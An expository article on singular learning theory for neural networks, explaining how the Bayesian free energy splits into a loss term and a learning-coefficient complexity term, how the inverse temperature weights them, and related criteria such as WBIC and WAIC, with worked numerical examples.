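# Bulk and boundary terms in neural network loss: singular learning theory, inverse temperature and the tracking of learning

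## Loss, temperature and singular models

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a single number that measures how badly its outputs fit the training examples. A falling loss shows that the network is improving, but it shows little about what the network has learned or how complicated its solution is. Several groups of researchers have therefore looked for a way to split the loss, or a closely related quantity, into parts that show what the network is learning.

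Two of these splits come from physicists and use the words "bulk" and "boundary", but for different things. *Bulk-boundary decomposition of neural networks* (Lee, Lee and Yi, 2025) divides the function that generates the training dynamics into a bulk part that does not depend on the data and a boundary part that does. *The world as a neural network* (Vanchurin, 2020) compares a bulk loss, which sums over all neurons, with a boundary loss, which sums over only the input and output neurons. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, has a two-term expansion that does not use those names. The leading term depends on the lowest loss the network can reach, and the smaller term depends on the shape of the loss around that minimum. A number called the inverse temperature sets their relative weight.

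The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory with his students and collaborators over about twenty years, as Daniel Murfet of the University of Melbourne told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Murfet's circle then brought the theory to deep learning. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) argued for applying it there in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) showed how to estimate its central quantity for a trained network in *The Local Learning Coefficient*.

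### Losses, the posterior and free energy

Take n training examples, each an input x_i with a target y_i, and a network with parameters w that assigns a probability p(y | x, w) to every possible target. The empirical loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the examples:

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w)

The usual training losses, such as cross-entropy, are of this kind. In regression, if the model for the target is the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, L_n(w) is half the mean squared error plus a constant.

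The population loss is the same average over the true distribution of the data, of which the training set is only a sample:

L(w) = −E[log p(y | x, w)]

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, writes the population loss as L(w) = S + K(w). Here S is the entropy of the true distribution, which is a lower bound on the loss for any choice of parameters, and K(w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero exactly when the network reproduces the true distribution. Singular learning theory concerns the geometry of L(w), but experimenters don't have access to L(w) in practice and work with the empirical loss L_n(w) instead.

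The theory does not follow one parameter setting through training. It describes a probability distribution over all of them. That distribution starts from a prior φ(w), a density that expresses which parameters are plausible before any data arrive, and reweights it by the loss. The result is the tempered posterior:

p_β(w) = φ(w) exp(−nβ L_n(w)) / Z_n(β)

The denominator is the normalising integral, which makes the probabilities add up to one:

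Z_n(β) = ∫ φ(w) exp(−nβ L_n(w)) dw

The factor β is the inverse temperature. If two parameter settings have equal prior density, their empirical losses differ by 0.01, and n is 1,000, then at β = 1 the better one has e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the posterior density of the worse one. At β = 0.1 the ratio is e, about 2.7. At β = 0 the posterior is the same as the prior. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, identifies β = 1 with ordinary Bayesian inference and the limit β = ∞ with maximum likelihood, where the posterior is concentrated on the best-fitting parameters. The name comes from statistical mechanics, where the same formula gives the probability of a physical state, with energy in place of the total loss n L_n(w). A small β corresponds to a high temperature, at which the system is often far from its lowest-energy states. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective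 Dimension of Neural Networks*, a tutorial on the theory, states that β acts as the inverse of the noise variance in the regression model.

The free energy is minus the logarithm of the normalising integral:

F_n(β) = −log Z_n(β)

(Watanabe's 2024 review also divides by β, which makes no difference at β = 1.) Restricting the integral to a region of parameter space gives that region's free energy. Regions with lower free energy hold more of the posterior, and a difference of 1 means about 2.7 times as much. A region can have low free energy because it contains parameters with very low loss, or because it contains a great many parameters with fairly low loss. For large n, the theory separates these two contributions.

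All of this concerns Bayesian learning, in which the posterior shifts as n grows. Practitioners train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which moves a single w in small steps. Murfet told Filan that applying conclusions about Bayesian learning to stochastic gradient descent is not rigorously justified, and that whether they carry over is an empirical question.

### Regular and singular models

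Classical statistics rests on two assumptions about a model. Different parameters must give different distributions, a property called identifiability, and the Fisher information matrix must be positive definite everywhere. The entries of that matrix are averages of products of first derivatives,

I(w)_jk = E[∂_j log p(y | x, w) · ∂_k log p(y | x, w)],

so it records how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in each parameter. If the matrix loses rank at some w, there is a direction in which a small step leaves the predictions unchanged to first order. Lau and colleagues call a model regular if it meets both conditions and singular if it fails either.

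Logistic regression with one input is regular as long as the input varies. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) shows that adding just two parameters turns this model into a one-layer network that is no longer regular, because infinitely many parameter settings give the constant function 1/2.

A network with two parameters is enough to see the geometry. Let it have one hidden unit with input weight b and output weight a,

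f(x) = a · tanh(bx),

and let the function it has to learn be zero, so that the targets are pure noise of variance 1. The population loss exceeds its minimum by

K(a, b) = ½ a² E[tanh²(bx)],

which for small b is close to a constant times a²b². It vanishes wherever a = 0 or b = 0. If a = 0 the hidden unit is disconnected from the output, and b can take any value. If b = 0 the unit always outputs tanh(0) = 0, and a can take any value. The best parameters therefore form two lines that cross at the origin. From the origin one can move along either line without changing the function, but any step that changes both weights at once does change it.

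The Fisher matrix has rank 1 along the lines, rank 0 at their crossing, and full rank everywhere else. Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, study the general family a·f(b, x) with f(0, x) = 0, which includes this network, and note that every point with a = 0 or b = 0 is singular. The lines have no area, so a parameter drawn at random almost certainly lies off them. But as n grows, the posterior concentrates around the lines instead of approaching a bell curve around a single point, as it would in the classical theory.

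Whether the trouble arises depends on the function the network has to learn. If the true function is a₀ tanh(b₀x) with a₀ and b₀ both non-zero, the loss has two isolated minima, (a₀, b₀) and its mirror image (−a₀, −b₀), and is close to quadratic around each. Watanabe therefore also defines regularity relative to the true distribution, as a unique minimum with a positive definite matrix of second derivatives. Apart from the harmless mirror image, the tanh network meets this definition unless the target is zero.

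Larger networks contain many copies of the same structure. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes a network of four tanh units whose target needs only one, so each of the three spare units contributes a term of the form a·tanh(bx) with nothing to fit. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through, are also degenerate for another reason. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones does not change the function, and Murfet and colleagues show that the Fisher matrix of such a network is degenerate at every nontrivial weight vector. Murfet considers this kind of symmetry a dull technicality because it is present almost everywhere. He is more interested in how the amount of degeneracy differs between solutions.

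### The learning coefficient

The rank of the Fisher matrix is a poor measure of how degenerate a model is. For example, if a model has a single parameter w and its excess loss is w⁴, the second derivative at the minimum is zero. Counting the curved directions therefore gives zero effective parameters, even though w affects the loss. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* uses this kind of failure to motivate measuring volume instead.

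Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters whose population loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero this volume shrinks according to

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which Watanabe's papers call the real log canonical threshold, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so that plenty of parameters do nearly as well as the best one.

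For an excess loss of w², the set where w² < ε is an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For w⁴ the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. In any regular model with d parameters, the excess loss near the minimum is a sum of d squares with positive coefficients. The set is then an ellipsoid with volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2, a result Watanabe states as a lemma. The steepness of the basin affects only c, so λ differs from "flatness" measures, which compute complexity from the second derivatives. If only eight of ten parameters appear in the sum of squares, λ is 8/2 = 4.

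The table compares these cases with the crossing lines of the tanh network, whose loss is simplified to a²b² on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1.

| Excess loss | V(ε) | λ | Factor by which V shrinks when ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 10 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 3.2 |
| a² + b² (regular, d = 2) | πε | 1 | 100 |
| a²b² (crossing lines) | 4ε^(1/2) · (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 5.9 |

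The tanh network with a zero target has λ = 1/2, while a regular model of the same size has λ = 1. The crossing of the lines affects only the logarithm, by raising m from 1 to 2; λ is 1/2 everywhere on the lines. Murfet and colleagues propose 2λ as the effective number of parameters. By this measure, the tanh network has one effective parameter when the target is zero and two when it is not, and the w⁴ model has half a parameter. Murfet and colleagues also show that λ never exceeds d/2 if the network can represent the truth exactly.

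Few losses are simple enough for their volume to be read off directly. Watanabe's general method is to change coordinates until the loss becomes a product of powers. A theorem of Hironaka from algebraic geometry guarantees that this is possible for analytic functions (smooth functions that equal their own power series). For example, Watanabe considers a small neural network model with excess loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Substituting c = ab(bt − 1), where t replaces c as the third coordinate, turns this into a²b⁴(t² + 1) and stretches volume by a factor of |a|b². The coordinates a and b each give a candidate for λ, equal to the coordinate's power in the stretching factor plus one, divided by its power in the loss. The candidates are (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for a and (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4 for b. λ is the smallest candidate over all the coordinate patches needed to cover the minimum, which here is 3/4, half the regular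 value of 3/2.

In the tanh network, λ jumps from 1/2 to 1 as soon as the target differs at all from zero, but no finite data set could reveal such a jump. Watanabe and Amari studied the region in between with a related model that has a single output weight and N input weights, and a target that weakens in proportion to 1/√n. The coefficient that governs the model's Bayesian prediction error equals 2λ at the two extremes and moves continuously from 1 towards N as the target gets stronger. For N = 2 and N = 3, it exceeds N at some strengths. So λ describes the limit of infinite data, and a network with finite data may behave as if its coefficient were between the two extremes.

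The definition so far covers the whole parameter space, but someone studying a trained network wants to know about the solution that training found. Lau and colleagues restrict the volume to a small ball around one local minimum of the population loss and call the exponent the local learning coefficient, or LLC. For instance, a loss of (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ has two minima with zero loss, with an LLC of 1/2 at w = −1 and 1/4 at w = 1. The learning coefficient of the whole space is the smaller of the two. When m = 1, the LLC is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss set each time the tolerance ε is halved. Exact values are known for only a few architectures, so researchers have to estimate the LLC by sampling for most networks.

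The LLC measures how much precision a particular model needs to implement a function, so a complex function can have a lower LLC than a simple one. Lau and colleagues construct an example with one parameter w between 0 and 1. The model outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 when the target is the identity but 1/16 when it is the lookup table, because the eighth power makes the loss extremely flat near w = 0. Lau and colleagues consider it an open question whether the LLC tracks the simplicity of functions in realistic networks.

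## How singular learning theory splits the loss into two terms

For large n, almost all of the posterior weight lies on nearly optimal parameters, and the learning coefficient describes their volume. Watanabe's expansion of the free energy therefore comes from measuring the volume of parameters at each level of loss, weighting each level as the posterior does, and taking the logarithm of the total.

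Let w₀ be a parameter with the lowest population loss, and from here on let K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) be the excess loss. If the network can represent the true distribution, L(w₀) is the entropy S, and K(w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence as before.

### From volume to free energy

It is easiest to leave out the noise in the training data at first, and to suppose that L_n(w) − L_n(w₀) equals K(w) exactly. The normalising integral then splits into two factors:

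Z_n(β) = exp(−nβ L_n(w₀)) · ∫ φ(w) exp(−nβ K(w)) dw

The first factor contains only the loss at the best parameter. The second depends on w only through K(w), so all parameters with the same excess loss t can go together. Let v(t) be their density, so that v(t) dt is the prior probability of an excess loss between t and t + dt. This is the derivative of the volume V(t), with volume measured by the prior, and for small t it behaves as

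v(t) ≈ c · t^(λ−1) · (−log t)^(m−1).

Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives this density from a zeta function, ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw. In coordinates that turn the excess loss into a product of powers, each coordinate u contributes an integral ∫ u^(2kz+h) du from 0 to 1, where 2k is the exponent of u in the excess loss and h is its exponent in the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume. The integral equals 1/(2kz + h + 1), which has a pole (becomes infinite) at z = −(h+1)/(2k). These poles are the candidates for λ from the previous section, with the sign reversed. The pole closest to zero is at −λ, and if m coordinates share it, their factors multiply to give 1/(z+λ)^m. Inverting the transform that takes the density to the zeta function turns this expression into t^(λ−1)(−log t)^(m−1), up to a constant.

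The next step is to weight each level of loss by exp(−nβt), which cuts off values of t much larger than 1/(nβ). Substituting s = nβt gives

∫ v(t) exp(−nβt) dt ≈ c · (nβ)^(−λ) ∫ s^(λ−1) (log(nβ) − log s)^(m−1) e^(−s) ds.

When n is large, log(nβ) is much larger than log s over the range of s that matters, and it comes out of the integral. What remains is the gamma function Γ(λ), which does not depend on n. The integral is therefore close to cΓ(λ) · (nβ)^(−λ) · (log nβ)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm of Z_n(β) now gives

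F_n(β) = nβ L_n(w₀) + λ log(nβ) − (m−1) log log(nβ) + O(1),

and at β = 1

F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1).

The O(1) is a remainder that does not grow with n. The leading term is n L_n(w₀), and the complexity term is λ log n. Watanabe states the β = 1 formula, with the noise included, as a theorem in his 2012 paper. His 2024 review gives the average over data sets at any fixed β.

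The leading term is much larger than the complexity term. With a million examples, a best loss of 0.5 and λ = 100, the leading term is 500,000 and the complexity term is about 1,380.

For a regular model with d parameters, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz introduced in 1978 for choosing between models. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, a tutorial, fits polynomials to noisy data from a quadratic curve and finds a BIC of 63.09 for a straight line, 62.80 for a quadratic and 64.83 for a cubic. The cubic fits slightly better than the quadratic, but its extra parameter adds ½ log n, which outweighs the improvement in fit. The complexity term is the same for every parameter setting in a regular model, but it can differ between regions of parameter space in a singular one.

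### The multiplicity

The crossing lines of the tanh network show where the log log n term comes from. If the excess loss is w₁²w₂² and the prior is uniform on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, both candidates for λ are 1/2, because each weight has power 2 in the loss and there is no stretching factor. Therefore λ = 1/2, and the tie makes m = 2, which produces the log log n term. If the loss were w₁²w₂⁴, the candidates would be 1/2 and 1/4, so λ would be the smaller one, 1/4, and m would be 1.

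The tie has a geometric meaning. The excess loss is below ε where |w₁w₂| < √ε, a star-shaped region with arms along both lines. Repeatedly halving w₁ divides an arm into strips, the first with w₁ between 1/2 and 1, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on. Each strip is half as long as the one before but twice as wide, so all of them have the same area. There are about ¼ log₂(1/ε) strips before the arm reaches the middle of the star, where |w₁| and |w₂| are both ε^(1/4). The logarithm comes from this number of strips. With w₁²w₂⁴, the strips have unequal areas and a few of them make up most of the total, so no logarithm appears.

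In this example the density is exactly v(t) = ¼ t^(−1/2) log(1/t), so we can compare the expansion with the true value of F_n − n L_n(w₀) at β = 1, still without noise.

| n | λ log n | log log n | λ log n − log log n | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.45 | 1.93 | 1.52 | 2.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.91 | 2.63 | 4.28 | 4.96 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10.36 | 3.03 | 7.33 | 8.05 |

The gap between the last two columns approaches a constant, 0.81. Treating the log log n term as a constant, which is easy to do because it grows so slowly, gives the wrong estimate of λ. A straight line in log n fitted to the true values at a thousand and a million examples has a slope of 0.42 instead of λ = 0.5.

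### The noise in the training data

The split holds despite random variation in the training data because this noise is common to all parameters and is contained in the leading term, n L_n(w₀). The noise can be larger than λ log n. If the loss of a single example at w₀ has a standard deviation of 1, n L_n(w₀) varies between data sets by about √n, which is 1,000 for a million examples. The leading term must therefore contain the empirical loss at w₀. Replacing n L_n(w₀) with n L(w₀) gives a formula that holds only on average over data sets.

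What is left is the noise in the difference between w and w₀. Near the best parameters the network's predictions are almost those of w₀, so this noise is small too. Watanabe writes

L_n(w) − L_n(w₀) = K(w) − √(K(w)/n) · ξ_n(w),

where ξ_n(w) has mean zero and a size that does not grow with n. On the set of best parameters, dividing by √K(w) gives 0/0, so ξ_n is undefined exactly where the posterior concentrates. Watanabe treats this as the second mathematical obstacle of the theory, after the measurement of volume near singularities. The same change of coordinates removes both, because in the new coordinates each example's contribution is divisible by √K. After that ξ_n is well defined everywhere and converges to a Gaussian process, that is, a random function whose values are jointly normal.

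With s = nβK(w) as before, the exponent −nβ(L_n(w) − L_n(w₀)) becomes −s + √(βs) ξ_n, which no longer has n as an explicit factor. The noise therefore multiplies the normalising integral by a random factor whose distribution converges as n grows. This factor changes only the bounded remainder in the free energy, and the coefficient of log n is still λ.

### The expected total loss

Computing a free energy directly means integrating over every parameter of the network. The average loss of posterior samples is much easier to obtain, and the two are linked by an exact identity. Differentiating F_n(β) with respect to β gives

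F_n′(β) = E_β[n L_n(w)],

where E_β is the average over the tempered posterior. The second derivative is minus the posterior variance of the total loss, so the expected total loss always falls as β rises, unless the loss is constant. If one differentiates the expansion term by term, nβL_n(w₀) becomes n L_n(w₀) and λ log(nβ) becomes λ/β:

E_β[n L_n(w)] ≈ n L_n(w₀) + λ/β.

The density of parameters leads to the same result. When m = 1 and there is no noise, the excess loss of a posterior sample has a density proportional to t^(λ−1) exp(−nβt), which is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). The total excess loss then has mean λ/β and standard deviation √λ/β. For λ = 100 and β = 1, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 10.

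Differentiating term by term is not a proof, however. The remainder in the free energy also depends on β, since the noise enters through √(βs) ξ_n, and its derivative need not be small. Watanabe's theorem avoids this problem by letting β shrink slowly as n grows. For β = β₀/log n, with β₀ a positive constant, Watanabe proves that

E_β[n L_n(w)] = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n/β₀ + U_n √(λ log n/(2β₀)) + O_p(1).

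The second term equals λ/β. U_n is a random variable that depends on the data set, with mean zero and a distribution that approaches a normal one. Its variance is below 1 if the model can represent the true distribution. O_p(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability. With β₀ = 1, the first two terms are n L_n(w₀) + λ log n, the same as in the free energy at β = 1. Watanabe uses the expected total loss at this temperature as a substitute for the free energy and calls it the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC).

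Relative to λ/β, the fluctuation has size U_n √(β/(2λ)), so at this temperature it shrinks only as 1/√(log n). In many models it is zero. In the one-parameter model with excess loss w², the noise term is proportional to w, which changes sign at the minimum, so its contributions from the two sides cancel. With w⁴ the noise term is proportional to w², which has the same sign on both sides, so the contributions don't cancel. Watanabe proves that U_n = 0 whenever the coordinates that determine λ allow this cancellation, as they do in every regular model and for w₁²w₂². His three-parameter network with excess loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴ does not allow it, because b appears to the fourth power.

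For example, in regression on the function w²x, with a true value of w = 0 and inputs scaled so that the excess loss is w⁴, λ/β is 3.45 when n = 1,000,000 and β = 1/log n. By Watanabe's formula, the U_n term varies between data sets with a standard deviation of 0.89.

At β = 1/log n, the multiplicity m adds only a near-constant term to the expected total loss. Differentiating −(m−1) log log(nβ) with respect to β gives −(m−1)/(β log(nβ)), which is close to −(m−1) at that β. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) notes that the expectation of WBIC therefore has no log log n term. On average, WBIC exceeds the free energy by about (m−1) log log n plus a constant. For the crossing lines at a million examples, without noise, WBIC is 5.86 above the leading term and the free energy is 4.96 above it. According to *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*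 (2019), the error of WBIC on a single data set is typically of order √(log n). This error comes from U_n.

If β stays fixed while n grows, the fluctuations do not fade at all. A regular model makes the reason clear. Its training loss is close to quadratic around ŵ, the parameter with the lowest training loss, and posterior samples scatter around ŵ. The scatter raises the total loss by d/(2β) on average. But ŵ has partly fitted the noise, so its total training loss is lower than that of w₀. If the model can represent the truth, the difference is half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d/2. Altogether,

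E_β[n L_n(w)] − n L_n(w₀) ≈ d/(2β) − ½χ²_d.

With ten parameters and β = 1, this is 5 minus a random number with mean 5 and standard deviation 2.2. On average the random number cancels the complexity term exactly, and posterior samples fit the training data no worse than the best parameter does. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, the first term, λ/β, is 69, while the random number is the same because the fitted noise does not depend on β. λ/β is therefore much larger than the noise only when β is small. According to Watanabe, the gain from fitting noise in singular models is typically much larger than d/2, because the best-fitting parameter can lie at the most favourable point on a whole set of minima.

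### Generalisation and training loss

The average size of that gain is the theory's second quantity, the singular fluctuation ν. Let V be the sum, over the training set, of the posterior variance of each example's log-likelihood. Then ν is defined as β/2 times the average of V over data sets, in the limit of large n.

Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, derives the losses of a learner that draws one parameter at random from the posterior, which he calls Gibbs estimation. On average over data sets, and up to terms smaller than 1/n, they are

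- on new data: L(w₀) + (λ/β + ν)/n
- on the training data: L(w₀) + (λ/β − ν)/n

The second line, multiplied by n, is the expected total loss at fixed β. It includes the effect of fitting noise, which the simple formula λ/β leaves out. Fitting noise lowers the training loss and raises the loss on new data by the same amount, both on average and for single data sets. If we measure each loss relative to that of w₀ on the same data, n times the sum of the two losses converges to 2λ/β.

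Bayesian prediction averages the predicted probabilities of all posterior samples before taking the logarithm. Averaging first gives a lower loss, and for large n the saving per example is half the posterior variance of the log-likelihood. In total that is V/2, whose mean is ν/β. Subtracting it from both lines gives Watanabe's formulas for the Bayes losses:

E[generalisation loss] = L(w₀) + (1/n) · [(λ − ν)/β + ν] + o(1/n)

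E[training loss] = L(w₀) + (1/n) · [(λ − ν)/β − ν] + o(1/n)

At β = 1 they simplify to L(w₀) + λ/n and L(w₀) + (λ − 2ν)/n. The first also follows from the free energy, which at β = 1 is minus the log-probability that the model assigns to the whole training set. The expected loss on the next example is therefore the rise in the average free energy from n to n + 1 examples. The leading term, nL(w₀), rises by L(w₀), and λ log n rises by about λ/n.

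In a regular model that can represent the truth, λ = ν = d/2 at every β, so the term divided by β vanishes from the Bayes losses. The generalisation loss is then L(w₀) + d/(2n) and the training loss is L(w₀) − d/(2n). Akaike based his information criterion for maximum likelihood on the gap between them, d/n. The quadratic picture can be used to check the Gibbs formulas. On new data, the distance between ŵ and w₀ adds a total of d/2 and the scatter around ŵ adds another d/(2β). On the training data, the scatter again adds d/(2β), but fitting noise subtracts d/2. These totals match λ/β + ν and λ/β − ν with λ = ν = d/2. If a regular model cannot represent the truth, λ is still d/2 but ν can take another value. In singular models λ and ν generally differ, so β remains in the formulas for the Bayes losses.

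Neither coefficient is known for a practical problem, but the gap between the two Bayes losses is 2ν/n, which on average equals βV/n, and V can be computed from posterior samples. Adding βV/n to the training loss gives an estimate of the generalisation loss called the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC). In *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2010) proves that for large n WAIC agrees with leave-one-out cross-validation on each data set. He also proves that the cross-validation error and the true generalisation error add up to 2λ/n, so when the cross-validation error is unusually low for a data set, the true generalisation error is unusually high.

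Watanabe tested the formulas in 2007 on a linear network with six inputs, six outputs and H hidden units. The task was to learn a linear map of rank 3 from 500 examples at β = 1. Exact values of λ are known for this model. He sampled the posterior with a Metropolis algorithm and averaged the generalisation error, which is the generalisation loss minus the entropy, over 25 data sets.

| Hidden units | Parameters d | Regular value d/(2n) | Theory λ/n | Measured error |
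|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.0284 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.0308 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.0330 |
| 6 | 72 | 0.072 | 0.034 | 0.0350 |

All four measurements are slightly above the theoretical value but within one standard error of it, and far from the regular value. Doubling the number of hidden units from three to six doubles the parameter count but raises the error by less than a quarter. With one or two hidden units, the network cannot represent a map of rank 3, and the errors were 6.2 and 3.0, at least a hundred times larger. The leading term largely determines the error in those two cases, and only the complexity term remains with three or more units. This is good evidence for the formulas in a small model with a known truth and careful sampling, but it does not test them on a deep nonlinear network.

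### What the theory assumes

These results all assume a fixed model, a fixed true distribution and independent examples whose number goes to infinity. Watanabe remarks in the 2024 review that even a huge training set is far from infinite for a deep network. This is partly because the O(1) remainder is constant in n but need not be small. For example, suppose a single parameter has a uniform prior on an interval of length 1, and the second derivative of the loss at the minimum is 0.0001. With a million examples, the parameter adds about 1.4 to the free energy, while ½ log n is 6.9, so the remainder is about −5.5. A large network can have many directions in which the loss is this flat.

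The parameter space must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Otherwise, the best fit may lie at infinity. Watanabe (2007) gives the example of fitting a·sin(bx) to data whose true function is zero. If b can grow without limit, a maximum-likelihood estimate never exists.

The log-likelihood must be an analytic function of the parameters, because Hironaka's theorem requires it. Tanh networks satisfy this condition, but ReLU units have a kink at zero, so the theorems do not automatically apply to ReLU networks. The prior must be an analytic function times a smooth positive one. If the prior is positive at the best parameters, λ depends only on the loss. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, is zero at the singularities. With this prior, λ is at least d/2.

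The most doubtful conditions for neural networks concern the set of best parameters. Every parameter in this set must give the same distribution, so that the leading term does not depend on which one is chosen as w₀. A model of a fair coin that allows only the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 for heads violates this condition. Both values have the same population loss, but after a million tosses their total empirical losses typically differ by about 400, while log n is only about 14.

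Watanabe also requires that, near the minimum, the variance of an example's excess log loss is at most a constant times its mean, K(w). The derivation assumes that the noise shrinks along with K(w), which would not happen without this condition. He shows that the condition holds if the model can represent the true distribution, and also if the true distribution is regular for the model. If neither is the case, the condition may fail, and the free energy can then behave differently. A deep network trained on natural data is singular and almost certainly cannot represent the true distribution exactly, so there is no general guarantee that it meets the condition.

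### The local version

The λ in the expansion so far belongs to the most degenerate of the best parameters. Lau and colleagues apply the expansion to the same kind of small ball B around one parameter w* that they use to define the LLC. Restricting the integral to the ball gives

F_n(B) = n L_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m(w*)−1) log log n + O_p(1),

with the local learning coefficient and the local multiplicity in place of the global values. Lau and colleagues leave out the log log n term, which is accurate only when the local multiplicity is 1.

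The local formula needs all the earlier assumptions to hold inside the ball, and w* must have the lowest population loss there. It does not have to be the best parameter overall, so a single network can have many different leading and complexity terms (the balance between them depends on β and n). *DSLT 2* points out that the minimum should also lie in the interior of the region. Suppose the excess loss is w on the interval from 0 to 1. The lowest point is then at the edge, where the loss still slopes. The volume below ε is ε, so the exponent is 1, twice the regular value for one parameter. That exponent reflects where the region ends, and moving the edge a little further down the slope would change which parameter has the lowest loss.

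Nobody can check the condition on w* directly, because it concerns the population loss. Experimenters instead use the parameter at which training stopped, which is at best close to a minimum of the empirical loss.

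## How the inverse temperature weights the two terms

The inverse temperature β enters the tempered posterior only as a multiplier of n, in the factor exp(−nβ L_n(w)). The product nβ also appears in both terms of the free energy expansion. The leading term, nβ L_n(w₀), grows in proportion to nβ, while the complexity term, λ log(nβ), where λ is the learning coefficient, grows only logarithmically. Multiplying β by ten makes the leading term ten times as large but adds only 2.3λ to the complexity term. As β increases, the posterior therefore gives more weight to low loss relative to a small learning coefficient.

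Lowering β has nearly the same effect as using less data. With 10,000 examples and β = 0.1, the two terms have the same weights as with 1,000 examples and β = 1. Only the noise differs, because an average over 10,000 examples is closer to the population loss than an average over 1,000.

Another way of writing the free energy shows what β trades off. Of all probability distributions q over the parameters, the tempered posterior is the one that minimises

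nβ E_q[L_n(w)] + KL(q ‖ φ),

and the minimum equals F_n(β). The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from the prior, which measures how far the learner has narrowed down the parameters. Without noise and with m = 1, the first term comes to nβ L_n(w₀) + λ at the minimum, and the second to λ log(nβ) − λ plus a constant. So only λ of the complexity term is extra loss. The rest is the cost of confining the parameters to a small part of the space.

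### Two competing solutions

Suppose that a network has two solutions. Solution A has a loss of 0.50 and a learning coefficient of 10, and solution B has a loss of 0.49 and a learning coefficient of 60. Ignoring the smaller terms, the free energies of their neighbourhoods are

F_A = 0.50 nβ + 10 log(nβ)

F_B = 0.49 nβ + 60 log(nβ)

B has the lower free energy once 0.01 nβ exceeds 50 log(nβ), which happens at nβ ≈ 54,500. That takes about 54,500 examples at β = 1 and about 545,000 at β = 0.1.

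| n | β | nβ | F_A − F_B | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | −361 | A |
| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 424 | B |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 | −361 | A |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 424 | B |

The switch from A to B is abrupt. The odds are more than 100 to 1 in favour of A at nβ = 54,000 and about 70 to 1 in favour of B at nβ = 55,000.

Moving from A to B lowers the loss by 0.0002 for each unit of λ, and the posterior shifts to B when this rate exceeds log(nβ)/(nβ). Dmitry, a writer on the forum LessWrong, informally describes tempering as an efficiency cutoff of this kind. In his example of a program that conjugates French verbs, the rule for regular verbs covers many cases and adds little complexity, while each irregular verb needs its own entry, so a program with a strict cutoff keeps the rule and drops the exceptions. He also notes that a network can always memorise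 one more training example, which improves accuracy by 1/n for a fixed increase in complexity, and that anything less efficient cannot compete. Apart from the logarithm, this is the same as the cutoff at β = 1. Dmitry concedes that real networks do not divide neatly into separate subroutines.

The crossing point can also be badly wrong at finite n. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a forum post critical of the theory, warns that the approximation can have very large errors in networks with many parameters. Suppose that B's extra 50 units of λ come from 100 parameters, each with a uniform prior on an interval of length 1, and that the loss has a second derivative of 0.0001 in each of them at the minimum. At the predicted crossing, the expansion adds 545 to B's free energy for these parameters. But moving all 100 from the middle of their range to the end raises the loss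 by only 0.00125, much less than the 0.01 difference in loss between A and B. If the solutions are otherwise alike, B has the lower free energy at every n, so there is no switch.

### The choice β = 1/log n

WBIC, the substitute for the free energy that Watanabe proposed, is the expected total loss at β = 1/log n. The reason for this choice is that the expected total loss is the derivative of F_n(β). Since the prior integrates to one, F_n(0) = 0, and therefore

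F_n(1) = ∫₀¹ E_β[n L_n(w)] dβ.

The free energy is the average of the expected total loss over all β between 0 and 1. The expected total loss falls steadily as β rises, so it equals this average at exactly one value of β, which Watanabe calls the optimal inverse temperature β*.

The excess over n L_n(w₀) is about λ/β, and the area under this curve between β = 1/n and β = 1 is λ log n. Below 1/n the posterior hardly differs from the prior, and this range adds only a bounded amount. Setting λ/β* equal to λ log n gives β* ≈ 1/log n. The unknown λ cancels, so β* can be approximated without knowing the geometry.

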